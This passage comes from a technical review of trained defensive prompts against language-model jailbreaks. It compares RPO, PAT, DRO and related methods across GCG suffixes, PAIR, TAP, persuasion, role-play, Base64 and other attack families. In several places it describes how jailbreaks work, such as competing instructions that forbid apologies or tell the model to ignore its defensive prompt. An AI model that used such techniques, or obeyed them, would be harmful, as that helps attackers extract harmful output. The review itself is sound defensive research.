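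The first training term requires harmful requests to score higher on refusal than they did with the original prompt, and harmless ones to score lower. A second term of the same form preserves the model's ability to recognise harm, and a third penalises changes to the rest of the activation. Without that penalty, a judge preferred the model's answers to ordinary instructions over a reference model's 52.6% of the time, down from 63.5%.

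Averaged over the eight models, DRO reduced compliance with plain AdvBench requests from 10.3% to 1.4%, and refusals of harmless questions from 7.1% to 2.0%. The researchers also trained vectors in the usual way, on target answers to the same 200 questions, and these left AdvBench compliance at 6.8%. Training with the direction therefore seems to work better than training on example answers, at least with so little data.

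The researchers then appended GCG suffixes optimised on Llama-2. Compliance was 54.1% without a defence, 13.3% with the hand-written prompt, 9.4% with the conventionally trained vectors and 3.1% with DRO. DRO never trains on jailbreaks, so GCG was an unseen kind of attack. But the test was easy, because the attacker did not adapt the suffixes to DRO or to most of the models, and the hand-written prompt already stopped most of the attacks. Zheng and colleagues did not test persuasion, role-play or PAIR.

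DRO also depends on how well the regression captures refusal, a limit that *The Safety Operator* (2026) points out in proposing a rival method. A small experiment by Zheng and colleagues supports this. When they estimated the direction with one hand-written prompt instead of three, compliance on a different set of harmful questions was 4.1%, up from 2.3%. More varied prompts may therefore help even when the training data contain no attacks.

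### Does refusal have only one direction?

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found cone-shaped regions of activation space, with up to five dimensions, in which every direction controls refusal. They found such regions in all the models they tested. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal and finds a different direction for each. But steering the model along any of these directions gives much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, which suggests that the categories have a good deal in common.

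Recognising harm may be another separate process. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. A jailbreak can suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

The number of directions matters when choosing the attack pool. If refusal depended on a single score, attacks would differ only in how far they lowered it, and a prompt that withstood the strongest attack would withstand all the others.

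With two features this no longer holds. Suppose each feature has strength 1 for a harmful request, and the model refuses if the total is above 1.5. Suffix attacks erase the first feature and role-play erases the second, so either attack lowers the total to 1 and succeeds. A defensive prompt can add 1.2 in all, divided between the features as the developer likes, but an attack that erases a feature also erases whatever the prompt added to it. The invented totals are:

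| | Under a suffix attack | Under a role-play attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defensive prompt | 1.0 (complies) | 1.0 (complies) |
| Trained on suffixes: adds 1.2 to the second feature | 2.2 (refuses) | 1.0 (complies) |
| Trained on both: adds 0.6 to each feature | 1.6 (refuses) | 1.6 (refuses) |

A more thorough suffix search would not have exposed the weakness to role-play, because suffixes never affect the second feature. Training on both suffixes and role-play stops both attacks but leaves a smaller margin against suffixes. Whether to train on one kind of attack or many therefore depends on how much the kinds overlap in what they attack.

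### The arguments over the pool

Training against a single family of attacks allows a deeper search. Enough compute for 500 GCG steps per request is enough for only 100 if it is split equally between GCG and four other families, and a weak search makes a defence look better than it is. The code is also simpler with one family, and the developer doesn't have to choose between optimising for the average and the worst case across families.

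The argument for using many kinds of attack is that a prompt trained against only one can overfit to it. A prompt that taught the model to refuse gibberish, for example, would not stop a fluent appeal to sympathy. Zhou and colleagues make this objection to PAT, although PAT did better than their own method, RPO, when other researchers tested both. Nasr and colleagues point out that training on attacks assumes a diverse set will generalise to unseen ones, as it does elsewhere in machine learning.

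None of the papers on RPO, PAT and ICAG varies the kinds of attack used in training while keeping the rest of training fixed. The best evidence comes from methods that change the model itself.

### What happened when researchers varied the pool

The question arose first for images, where kinds of attack differ in the changes they allow, such as a tiny change to every pixel or a large change to a few. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found that training on several kinds gave some robustness to all of them, but less against each than training on that kind alone. Maini, Wong and Kolter, in their paper on the union of perturbation models, got better results with a single search that tries a move of each kind at every step and keeps the one that raises the loss most.

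For language models, Liu, Xu and Liu (2024) tried a broad pool of attacks in *Adversarial Tuning*, which trains first on optimised token strings and then on jailbreaks reworded in natural language. *MixAT* (2025) is more informative because it compares narrow and broad pools on the same model. It uses continuous attacks and persuasive paraphrases of harmful requests, which a language model writes using 40 strategies from PAP.

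If $\mathcal{R}(x)$ is the set of paraphrases of request $x$ and $\mathcal{B}$ the set of small shifts to the input vectors, one can combine the two in different ways:

$$\text{DualAT: } \mathcal{R}(x) \cup (x + \mathcal{B}) \qquad\qquad \text{MixAT: } \mathcal{R}(x) + \mathcal{B}$$

DualAT trains on either a paraphrase or a shifted version of the plain request. MixAT shifts the paraphrase in half of its training batches, so that a single attack combines both changes, and shifts the plain request in the other half. In a further version, 10% of the training attacks are shifted GCG suffixes.

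The table gives success rates on Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, for 40 harmful requests. "At least one" is the share of requests that succeeded in any of the tests, which include TAP, AutoDAN and the undisguised request.

| Training attacks | Persuasion | PAIR | GCG | Human-written | At least one | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
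| GCG only (R2D2) | 65.0% | 7.5% | 0% | 45.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Persuasion only | 2.5% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 57.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Continuous only (CAT) | 25.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% | 0% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| DualAT | 2.5% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| MixAT | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 5.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with GCG | 0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

Every narrow pool of attacks left a serious gap in the defense. R2D2 stopped GCG completely but let through 65% of persuasion attacks, and training on persuasion alone let through 55% of GCG attacks. An attacker who could try every attack succeeded on 27 to 31 of the 40 requests against defenses trained on narrow pools and on 9 against DualAT, a difference too large to be luck. The differences among the three broad pools, at 9, 6 and 3 requests, are much less certain.

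R2D2's good result against PAIR also needs care, because some of what looks like transfer from GCG may be a greater tendency to refuse. The model refused two thirds of the harmless requests. When Yu and colleagues used R2D2 to train Mistral-7B, the model that Zephyr derives from, the trained model answered 80% of harmless requests, but PAIR succeeded 39.5% of the time.

Broad pools can have the same problem. On Llama-3-8B, MixAT cut the "at least one" rate from 90.0% to 25.0%, but the share of harmless requests the model answered also fell, from 98.0% to 40.0%. Continuous attacks seem to be responsible for this second drop, because the model answered only 48.4% of harmless requests after training on them alone, compared with 84.4% after training on persuasion alone.

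Adding GCG raised the estimated cost of training Zephyr from $10.60 to $80.20, even with 100 search steps per attack instead of the 500 used in testing. With Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model from Alibaba, the cost rose from $30.20 to $242.70, and the "at least one" rate fell from 15% to 5%, or from 6 requests to 2.

*MixAT* also includes the kind of control that ICAG lacked. When the researchers generated all the training attacks in advance on the original model, the "at least one" rate rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr (the text gives 12.5% where the main table has 15%) and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama-3-8B. Refreshing the attacks during training therefore helped, and on Llama-3-8B freezing them raised the rate more than leaving out GCG did.

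### A comparison with the model frozen

Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) report a different result in *AttentionSwitch* for a defence that is closer to a prompt. It leaves the model's weights alone and learns to strengthen or weaken the output of 20% of the model's attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. They trained it on 15 harmful and 15 harmless examples, changing only the source of the harmful ones. The success rates below are averages over five models. The last column covers 250 harmless requests that look harmful.

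| Harmful training examples | GCG | Human-written | PAIR | All nine attacks | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 30.5% | 42.8% | 51.1% | 28.8% | 8.6% |
| 15 plain requests | 4.4% | 5.6% | 6.2% | 3.6% | 10.3% |
| 15 human-written jailbreaks | 2.5% | 1.1% | 1.5% | 1.7% | 11.1% |
| 15 GCG attacks | 1.9% | 6.3% | 7.7% | 2.8% | 11.4% |
| 5 of each | 2.4% | 11.3% | 7.7% | 3.4% | 10.1% |

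Obidov and colleagues emphasise how similar the overall averages are, but six of the nine attacks are optimised token strings, so we can't infer much from those averages about attacks in ordinary language. In the separate columns, training on human-written jailbreaks protected almost as well against GCG as training on GCG did, but training on GCG protected no better against PAIR or human-written jailbreaks than training on plain requests did.

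If a developer can train on only one family of attacks, this favours human-written jailbreaks, which are also free to collect. They may work better partly because they vary a great deal. *MixAT* similarly credits the variety of its 40 persuasion strategies for the protection they give against other kinds of jailbreak. The variety of the attacks may matter more than the number of families.

The mixed pool did surprisingly badly against human-written jailbreaks. On DeepSeek-7B, these jailbreaks succeeded 27.2% of the time, compared with 6.8% after training on plain requests alone, even though a third of the mixed pool's harmful examples were human-written. Repeating the training with three random seeds gave almost the same overall average, so an unlucky seed is probably not the cause. Enlarging the mixed pool from 15 harmful examples to 60 lowered the rate to 1.3%. Five examples may be too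 few to represent a family of attacks. If so, a small pool works better when it covers one varied family instead of three.

The test was also fairly weak, because the attackers did not search against the defended model. When Obidov and colleagues let GCG search against the defence trained on plain requests, its success rate rose from 4.4% to 11.1%. They didn't repeat this for the other pools, so a stronger attacker might have revealed larger differences between the pools. Yu and colleagues' results support this possibility, since training on plain requests hardly helped against GCG on Mistral-7B.

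### Would the results hold for a short prompt?

A text prompt can store far less information than AttentionSwitch or fine-tuned weights. Each of Llama-2's 32,000 tokens carries at most about 15 bits, so a 20-token suffix holds at most about 300 bits. Training AttentionSwitch sets tens of thousands of continuous numbers, and fine-tuning usually adjusts millions. A short prompt may therefore be unable to hold a separate defence for each family of attacks, and training on many families could produce a compromise that is mediocre against all of them. The same limit should make it harder to overfit the prompt to the quirks of one family.

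Fine-tuning can also teach a model to refuse for reasons it didn't use before, while a prompt can only draw on what the model has already learned. This may be why training on plain requests works so well in AttentionSwitch and DRO, which leave the weights unchanged. Xiong and colleagues also trained their defensive suffixes on plain requests only, and the suffixes still blocked most static jailbreaks.

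In its present form, ReFAT's method probably cannot train a prompt. Zheng and colleagues found that safety prompts work largely by moving activations towards refusal, and ReFAT removes that movement at every layer, so the outer loop would have little left to improve. Subtracting a fixed amount of the refusal direction, instead of removing it completely, would at least let the prompt compensate by moving activations further towards refusal.

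Some attacks matter more for a defensive prompt than for a defence trained into the model's weights. The prompt sits in the same input as the attacker's message, so an attacker can tell the model to ignore it, reinterpret it or treat it as part of a story. Comparisons of fine-tuned models would not show how much a prompt gains from training on such attacks.

Training on more kinds of attack need not slow the outer loop. At each step, RPO tests 64 candidate suffixes on 25 attacks, which takes 1,600 runs of the model. Because RPO keeps only the strongest attack for each request, adding more families leaves that number unchanged. Averaging over five families instead would raise it to 8,000. Generating the additional attacks does take more compute, but continuous attacks need little of it and require only the frozen model's gradients, so a developer could adapt MixAT's combination of attacks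 to train a defensive prompt without running GCG.

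## Does a trained prompt stop kinds of attack it never met in training?

A trained prompt stops some unseen kinds of attack on some models. Zhou and colleagues report that their prompts protect against kinds of attack left out of training, and Mo and colleagues report almost complete protection against such attacks. When Obidov and colleagues tested RPO, PAT and DRO on five models, RPO and PAT gave two of them almost no protection, even against the kinds of attack each method trains on.

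### RPO against the attacks it trained on

RPO's results on familiar attacks provide a baseline. JailbreakBench supplies ready-made attacks from the same three sources as RPO's training pool (PAIR, GCG and the AIM template). Zhou and colleagues trained the suffix on Llama-2-7B and tested it on that model and five others. Each cell gives the ASR without the suffix, then with it.

| | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen | Llama-2-13B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
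|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 82% → 16% | 4% → 0% | 68% → 4% | 2% → 1% | 76% → 6% | 50% → 6% |
| GCG | 58% → 0% | 2% → 0% | 11% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 34% → 0% | 1% → 0% |
| AIM | 79% → 70% | 0% → 0% | 58% → 45% | 1% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

The GCG row is weak evidence for RPO because almost any defence stops these prepared suffixes. On Vicuna, SmoothLLM, a few example refusals and a filter for unnatural text each cut GCG's ASR to 1%. PAIR is a better test. On GPT-4, PAIR's ASR was 6% with RPO and 10% with the example refusals, the next best defence. Against AIM on Vicuna, RPO was one of the weaker defences, while having a model rephrase the user's message cut the ASR to 15%.

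### RPO against held-out families

Zhou and colleagues then attached the same suffix to four models and ran six attacks from HarmBench. Only GCG and PAIR were in the training pool. The other four were AutoDAN, TAP, PAP and "few-shot", in which an attacker model writes new attempts after seeing examples of earlier ones.

| | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | TAP | Few-shot | PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
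| Vicuna-13B | 65.6% → 17.7% | 50.3% → 32.5% | 65.9% → 59.5% | 53.6% → 37.2% | 32.2% → 13.0% | 20.1% → 17.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 31.9% → 6.7% | 9.4% → 5.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 9.1% → 7.8% | 5.0% → 0.0% | 2.7% → 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 42.6% → 9.3% | 36.3% → 29.4% | 6.5% → 3.2% | 38.9% → 33.0% | 27.6% → 25.9% | 11.3% → 10.0% |
| GPT-4 | 22.3% → 9.0% | 33.8% → 31.2% | 0.5% → 0.2% | 37.6% → 35.8% | 9.3% → 7.0% | 11.6% → 10.9% |

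(The figure of 17.7% for GCG on Vicuna follows from the reported average of 29.6% over the six attacks.)

Zhou and colleagues emphasise that ASR falls for all the attacks and models, which is true apart from AutoDAN on Llama-2, where there was nothing to reduce. But the size of the fall differs a great deal between the trained and the held-out families:

| | Average fall, trained families | Average fall, held-out families | Share of successes removed, trained | Share of successes removed, held-out |
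|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 33 points | 11 points | 57% | 26% |
| Llama-2-7B | 15 points | 2 points | 72% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20 points | 3 points | 51% | 14% |
| GPT-4 | 8 points | 1 point | 28% | 9% |

The falls in points exaggerate the gap, since several held-out attacks rarely worked in the first place. The last two columns allow for this by dividing each average fall by the average ASR without a defence. The gap becomes much smaller on Llama-2, the model Zhou and colleagues used for training, but stays large on the other three. On GPT-4 it isn't clear that the suffix helped against held-out families at all, because the falls range from 0.3 to 2.3 points and a success rate of 10% on 400 requests has a standard error of 1.5 points.

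Most of the gap between the training attacks and the held-out ones comes from GCG, so the gap is weak evidence that RPO overfitted to its training attacks. RPO was trained on PAIR but not on TAP, a closely related method, and it lowered the ASR of both by similar amounts. PAIR's ASR fell by 17.8, 4.4, 6.9 and 2.6 points on the four models, and TAP's by 16.4, 1.3, 5.9 and 1.8. GCG's fell by between 13 and 48 points. GCG suffixes are also the attacks most likely to fail when the input changes at all, so part of that fall may come from the added text rather than from RPO's training.

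The kind of request seems to matter at least as much as the kind of attack. On GPT-4, the suffix cut PAIR's ASR by 44 points on JailbreakBench but by less than 3 on HarmBench. PAIR was in the training pool, so an unfamiliar attack can't explain the difference. Zhou and colleagues point out that HarmBench contains kinds of request that their 25 training instructions didn't cover, such as copyright infringement and requests that refer to supplied background material. The two benchmarks also use different judges, which may also contribute to the difference. A developer who had looked only at JailbreakBench would have greatly overestimated the protection, even against an attack used in training.

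### PAT's results

Mo and colleagues trained PAT only on GCG-type suffixes, so none of the other attack families in their tests appeared in training. Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B each had their own prefix, while the GPT models shared a prefix trained on the two Vicuna models.

| | GCG | AutoDAN | ICA | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 92% → 1% | 72% → 5% | 56% → 0% | 79% → 1% | 55% → 2% |
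| Llama-2-7B | 36% → 0% | 20% → 2% | 0% → 0% | 60% → 1% | 47% → 1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92% → 4% | 37% → 2% | 0% → 0% | 63% → 5% | 19% → 2% |
| GPT-4 | 5% → 0% | 7% → 0% | 10% → 0% | 34% → 2% | 20% → 2% |

Here the prefix works practically as well against unseen kinds of attack as against the kind it was trained on. If these figures are right, a prefix trained only against gibberish suffixes also stops attacks that use fluent role-play or in-context examples.

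The Llama-2 results can't show that adversarial training is responsible for PAT's low ASR, because every prompt-based defence in the same tests brought the model's average ASR below 1.5%. The average was 1.4% with the hand-written Self-Reminder, 1.2% with a few example refusals, and 1.0% with DRO, which trains on no jailbreaks. PAT was only slightly lower at 0.8%. The methods differ more on Vicuna, where the average was 16.8% with example refusals, 10.0% with DRO and 1.8% with PAT.

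Mo and colleagues also tried five human-written attacks, on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 only. Three use instructions that compete with the model's safety training: AIM, an order to begin with an enthusiastic sentence, and a list of rules that forbids apologies and disclaimers. The other two hide the request in Base64 or in Bengali. With PAT, their ASRs were 0% to 4%. The most striking result was for Base64 on GPT-3.5, where PAT cut the ASR from 32% to 2%, while Self-Reminder left it at 13% and example refusals left it at 27%.

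Mo and colleagues conjecture that the prefix works across languages because it is gibberish rather than plain English. A comparison with a readable prefix trained in the same way would have tested this. Results from Xiong and colleagues give some reason to doubt it. On Llama-2, Base64 attacks succeeded 99% of the time without a defence, but only 3% with Self-Reminder and 1% with their own readable suffix. The undefended rate is suspicious, because a small model from 2023 would often fail to decode Base64 correctly. Some of those "successes" may be confused answers that contained no refusal.

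The human-written tests leave out Vicuna, where they would have been most informative. It is much easier to jailbreak with templates than either GPT model, and AIM still succeeded on it 70% of the time with RPO in place.

### A new family on a new model

Developers who borrow a prompt trained on another model often need it to stop new kinds of attack too. Mo and colleagues tested this by training prefixes on Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, and using each prefix on all four models against GCG, ICA and PAIR. The attack success rate fell substantially in every combination. For example, the prefix from Llama-3-8B cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 92% to 2%.

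Each model did best with its own prefix, and prefixes transferred better between Llama-2 and Llama-3 than between other pairs. Mo and colleagues attribute this to similar architectures and training data. The same explanation would fit RPO's HarmBench results, where the suffix cut the success rate of held-out attacks by a larger proportion on the model it was trained on than on any other. It doesn't explain why PAT's prefix worked so well on GPT-4, which has no known relation to Vicuna, while RPO's suffix lowered TAP's success rate there by less than 2 percentage points.

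### The 2026 re-test

Obidov and colleagues ran the largest outside comparison while developing their own method, Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization, which generates a new defensive vector for each input. They tested PAT, RPO and DRO against nine types of input, with 230 prompts for each type. Six types are optimised token strings made by GCG and related methods. The other three are PAIR attacks, human-written jailbreaks and plain harmful requests. They measured the benign pass rate on 500 harmless requests that look harmful, such as one from someone who "bombed" a test and wants help with an apology.

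Average ASR over the nine types was as follows:

| | No defence | PAT | RPO | DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 6.8% | 5.7% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 9.6% | 8.7% | 3.5% | 6.1% |
| Vicuna-13B | 35.4% | 21.3% | 3.0% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 59.5% | 62.1% | 58.0% | 40.1% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 71.2% | 69.3% | 71.4% | 62.9% |

And these are the benign pass rates, followed by the MMLU scores:

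| | No defence | PAT | RPO | DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 94.5%; 65.5 | 75.8%; 42.8 | 70.6%; 47.7 | 92.4%; 47.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 69.4%; 50.2 | 68.4%; 38.1 | 70.0%; 39.3 | 76.2%; 33.9 |
| Vicuna-13B | 90.9%; 54.7 | 79.0%; 40.6 | 11.8%; 26.0 | 85.4%; 33.9 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 91.5%; 47.1 | 86.8%; 32.2 | 97.6%; 34.3 | 95.4%; 37.5 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 96.5%; 60.8 | 96.2%; 57.6 | 89.2%; 49.9 | 98.0%; 45.9 |

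RPO's suffix evidently damaged Vicuna's answers in general. The second table shows that, with the suffix in place, Vicuna answered only 11.8% of the harmless requests and scored 26.0 on MMLU, about what random guessing would earn with four choices per question. A model that can't answer anything properly is also hard to jailbreak, so RPO's 3.0% on Vicuna is less impressive than it looks.

PAT did worst against human-written jailbreaks. Their ASR on Vicuna was 79.8% without a defence and 77.4% with the prefix, and on Llama-3, Llama-2 and DeepSeek it was 3 to 6 points higher with the prefix than without. This looks like the failure one would expect from training on a single family, but PAT did badly against that family too:

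| Average over the five models | GCG | PAIR | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 37.9% | 52.8% | 61.1% |
| PAT | 33.6% | 47.9% | 63.0% |
| RPO | 26.3% | 36.7% | 43.0% |
| DRO | 22.5% | 37.0% | 46.2% |

PAT removed 11% of GCG's successes and 9% of PAIR's. We can learn very little about transfer to other attacks from a prefix that barely works against the attacks it was trained on. RPO's standard recipe includes all three of these families, so its results don't measure transfer to held-out families either.

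DRO had the lowest average ASR over the five models, at 25.4%, compared with 27.7% for RPO and 33.4% for PAT. Without Vicuna, where RPO's result is misleading, the averages are 27.7% for DRO, 33.9% for RPO and 36.5% for PAT, compared with 36.8% for undefended models. DRO also kept the benign pass rate at the level of the undefended models. Of the three, only DRO trains without an attacker, and every jailbreak in the test was new to it. These results therefore don't support the view that training against an attacker is what makes a prompt generalise. They don't prove that the inner loop is useless, though, because DRO also differs in using learned vectors, which can be adjusted more finely than tokens.

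### Why do the results disagree?

Results for RPO disagree less than they first appear to. Three groups tested an RPO suffix on Llama-2-7B, using different attacks and judges, and found similar relative reductions in ASR. Zhou and colleagues found that average ASR on HarmBench fell from 9.7% to 3.2% (a 67% reduction). Xiong and colleagues found a fall from 51.5% to 16.8% (67%), and Obidov and colleagues from 9.6% to 3.5% (63%). Some of this agreement is probably coincidence, because the attacks differed so much, but two of the three groups were promoting rival methods and had no reason to overstate RPO's effect.

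The tests by Xiong and colleagues also give the best evidence that RPO helps against held-out families on this model:

| Llama-2-7B | No defence | RPO | Self-Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (trained) | 55% | 19% | 4% |
| PAIR (trained) | 10% | 6% | 2% |
| AutoDAN (held out) | 64% | 28% | 0% |
| ICA (held out) | 69% | 42% | 29% |
| TAP (held out) | 12% | 6% | 0% |
| Base64 (held out) | 99% | 0% | 3% |

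RPO prevented between 39% and 100% of each held-out attack's successes, about the same range as for the attacks used in training. Its protection therefore does carry over to unseen attacks on Llama-2. However, the hand-written reminder needed no training and did better against every attack except Base64, though it reduced helpfulness more.

The reported results for PAT conflict seriously. Mo and colleagues report that it removed 98% of successful attacks on Llama-2-7B, while Obidov and colleagues report 9%. On Vicuna the figures are 97% and 40%, but Mo and colleagues used the 7B version and Obidov and colleagues used the 13B.

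Some of this may come from how Obidov and colleagues set up the rival defences. They give no settings for PAT, RPO or DRO, and they don't name the judge. Their training set contained 50 examples of GCG and human-written jailbreaks, but they don't say whether they used it for the rival methods too. If they trained PAT on fixed examples without its own attacker, they left out an essential part of the method.

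The MMLU scores are another reason to be cautious about the re-test. PAT lowered Llama-2's score by 12 points in the re-test but by only 0.3 in Mo and colleagues' own test. RPO lowered it by 11 points in the re-test but not measurably in Zhou and colleagues' test, and Xiong and colleagues, using the published suffix, found only a slight loss of helpfulness. Obidov and colleagues may have used poorly trained prompts, or the extra text may have interfered with how they extracted the model's chosen letter.

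A smaller problem with the baseline is that the undefended models must have faced a somewhat different set of prompts. The defended models' ASRs all correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 230, but the undefended models' ASRs do not. Differences of one or two points between the columns therefore mean little, and PAT's apparent harm on Llama-3 and Llama-2 may not be real.

Lenient scoring in Mo and colleagues' own tests may also have helped PAT. They counted a PAIR or TAP attack as successful only if the response received the maximum harm score. That rule alone can't explain much of the conflict, because it applied equally to the undefended model, and PAIR still succeeded 79% of the time on undefended Vicuna.

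The attacks also vary enormously in strength from paper to paper, even when they share a name and a target. These are the success rates on undefended Llama-2-7B:

| | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPO paper, JailbreakBench | 2% | not tested | 4% | not tested |
| RPO paper, HarmBench | 31.9% | 0% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| PAT paper | 36% | 20% | 60% | 47% |
| Defensive Prompt Patch paper | 55% | 64% | 10% | 12% |
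| 2026 re-test | 12.0% | not tested | 3.8% | not tested |

Without a defence, PAIR succeeds anywhere from 3.8% to 60% of the time, so comparing one paper's 1% success rate under a defence with another's 5% makes little sense. The share of successes a defence removes within a single paper is a safer measure, but it is still imperfect because an attack that barely works is easier to stop.

The defensive prompt's position in the input could also matter. PAT puts its prefix before the user's message, so a long role-play template comes between the prefix and the answer, while RPO puts its suffix after the message. Xiong and colleagues found that their own defensive text worked better on Llama-2 as a suffix than as a prefix. In the re-test, human-written jailbreaks succeeded 9.6% of the time on Llama-2 with RPO and 27.4% with PAT. But RPO normally trains on human-written jailbreaks and PAT doesn't,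 so this comparison can't separate the effect of position from that of training data.

PAT's benign term appears to make little difference to harmless requests that look harmful, as one might expect given that it uses ordinary search questions. Excluding Vicuna, where RPO's suffix broke the model, the average benign pass rate is 81.8% with PAT and 81.9% with RPO, which has no benign term. Undefended models averaged 87.9%.

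Each group's method did best in that group's own tests. Zhou and colleagues ranked RPO first, Mo and colleagues PAT, Xiong and colleagues Defensive Prompt Patch, and Obidov and colleagues Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization, which had an average ASR below 1.5% on every model. This can happen without dishonesty, because researchers tune their own method until it works and usually run the others once with default settings. PAT's near-zero figures and its near-total failure in the re-test are therefore both suspect, and no group without a competing method has yet settled the question.

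### Do prompts only strengthen refusal that is already there?

Zhou and colleagues suggest that RPO only amplifies a model's existing tendency to refuse. If so, that would explain why the suffix works on other models and against other attacks, and why it did so little against AIM on Vicuna.

If the idea is right, prompts should help models that already refuse well and do little for those that don't. The re-test results broadly fit this. Without a defence, Llama-2, Llama-3 and Vicuna complied with 0.7%, 1.3% and 2.9% of plain harmful requests, DeepSeek with 26.2% and OpenChat with 62.9%. RPO cut successful attacks by over 60% on each of the first three models, by 3% on DeepSeek and not at all on OpenChat. DRO cut them by between 37% and 76% on the first three, by 33% on DeepSeek and by 12% on OpenChat. PAT was less consistent and clearly helped only Vicuna.

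OpenChat's response to plain requests complicates this account, because its compliance fell from 62.9% to 25.7% with PAT, 35.2% with RPO and 24.4% with DRO. The model did have a tendency to refuse, and all three prompts strengthened it considerably, with the protection disappearing only when an attack was present.

One can check how surprising this is with a simple model of amplification. Suppose a prompt makes the model more inclined to refuse by the same amount whatever the input. In terms of odds, it divides the odds of compliance by a constant $k$. If $p$ is the success rate without the prompt and $p'$ the rate with it, then

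$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For plain requests on OpenChat with PAT, the odds of compliance fell from 1.70 to 0.345, so $k$ is about 4.9. Applying the same factor to the attacks gives these predictions:

| OpenChat with PAT | No defence | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ (optimised strings) | 60% | 24% | 65% |
| GCG | 69% | 31% | 65% |
| Human-written | 95% | 78% | 94% |
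| PAIR | 97% | 87% | 95% |

Even under this model, PAT would leave most PAIR and human-written attacks working, because they succeed so often without it. So a prompt can strengthen refusal considerably and still look useless on a weakly trained model.

The first two rows are harder to explain. PEZ, another method of searching for token strings, succeeded slightly less often on undefended OpenChat than plain requests did, so the strings didn't help the attack by themselves. Yet adding them seems to have cancelled the prefix's whole effect. RPO and DRO show the same pattern, with PEZ succeeding 70% and 60% of the time. Simple amplification can't produce this. A possible explanation is that the prompt's influence on a weakly trained model is fragile, so any stretch of odd text in the input disrupts it.

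The difference could also come from the harmful requests themselves. Obidov and colleagues drew them from three benchmarks and don't say how they divided them among the attacks. The plain requests may have come mostly from AdvBench, whose style the prompts were trained on, and the PEZ attacks mostly from HarmBench. Running the same 230 requests with and without random text appended would show which explanation is right.

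RPO's result on Vicuna doesn't fit the amplification idea. Undefended Vicuna answered 91% of the harmless requests that look harmful, so it had little tendency to refuse them, yet adding the suffix cut that rate to 11.8%. A discrete search that scores only refusal can evidently do more than strengthen a model's existing tendency to refuse. Zhou and colleagues saw no unnecessary refusals on benign prompts with their own suffix, which suggests that the outcome depends on which suffix the search finds.

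An earlier result also conflicts with the claim that trained prompts can't protect weakly trained models. In a workshop version of the RPO paper, Zhou and colleagues reported that a suffix cut the ASR on Starling-7B from 84% to 8.66% across 20 jailbreaks, some of them held out. Starling is a further-trained version of OpenChat 3.5, the model on which RPO gave no protection in the re-test. The further training may have made Starling more likely to refuse. Otherwise, the two results are hard to reconcile except by differences in how the groups trained and tested the suffixes.

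### Newer models

All five models in the re-test date from April 2024 or earlier, and most of the evidence on PAT and RPO comes from models at least that old. If the amplification explanation is roughly right, prompts should work better on newer models with more thorough safety training, though they will have fewer successful attacks left to stop.

Tests of hand-written system prompts give some idea of what to expect. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) compares a role-oriented prompt, which gives the model a safe character to play, with a task-oriented one, which adds safety instructions to the task. Neither prompt was trained on attacks, so every kind of attack in the test was unseen. The table gives the share of attacked AdvBench requests that the model failed to handle safely.

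| | No defence | Role-oriented prompt | Task-oriented prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (2023) | 13.5% | 4.5% | 7.3% |
| Qwen-7B (2023) | 21.0% | 5.4% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3-8B (2025) | 24.4% | 1.2% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning before it answers | 48.0% | 9.2% | 22.6% |

Without a defence, the newer Qwen model was no safer than the old one, but the role-oriented prompt worked better on it, removing 95% of the failures. This may be because newer models follow system prompts more reliably. If so, a prompt's effect would depend on how reliably the model follows it as well as on the model's existing tendency to refuse. Letting the same model reason first doubled the failures and made both prompts less effective. RPO and PAT optimise the first few words of the answer, but a reasoning model writes a long passage before the answer, so there is no particular reason to expect their prompts to work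 better.

These attacks were static and the requests came from a benchmark in use since 2023, so the 1.2% is probably optimistic. Even so, on Qwen3-8B without reasoning, an adversarially trained prompt could improve on one written by hand by at most about one percentage point in a test like this. Only a harder test could show whether the training was worthwhile.

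## Can transfer to unseen attacks be proved?

Nobody has proved that a defensive prompt trained on some kinds of jailbreak will stop other kinds. Zhou and colleagues offer a proof for RPO, but it makes a basic error by leaving the defended model's response out of its measure of success against a new attacker. Standard statistical theory can give guarantees for new requests, but only with far more training requests than the 25 RPO uses. It can give guarantees for new attack families only under assumptions that jailbreaks don't meet.

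### RPO's four results

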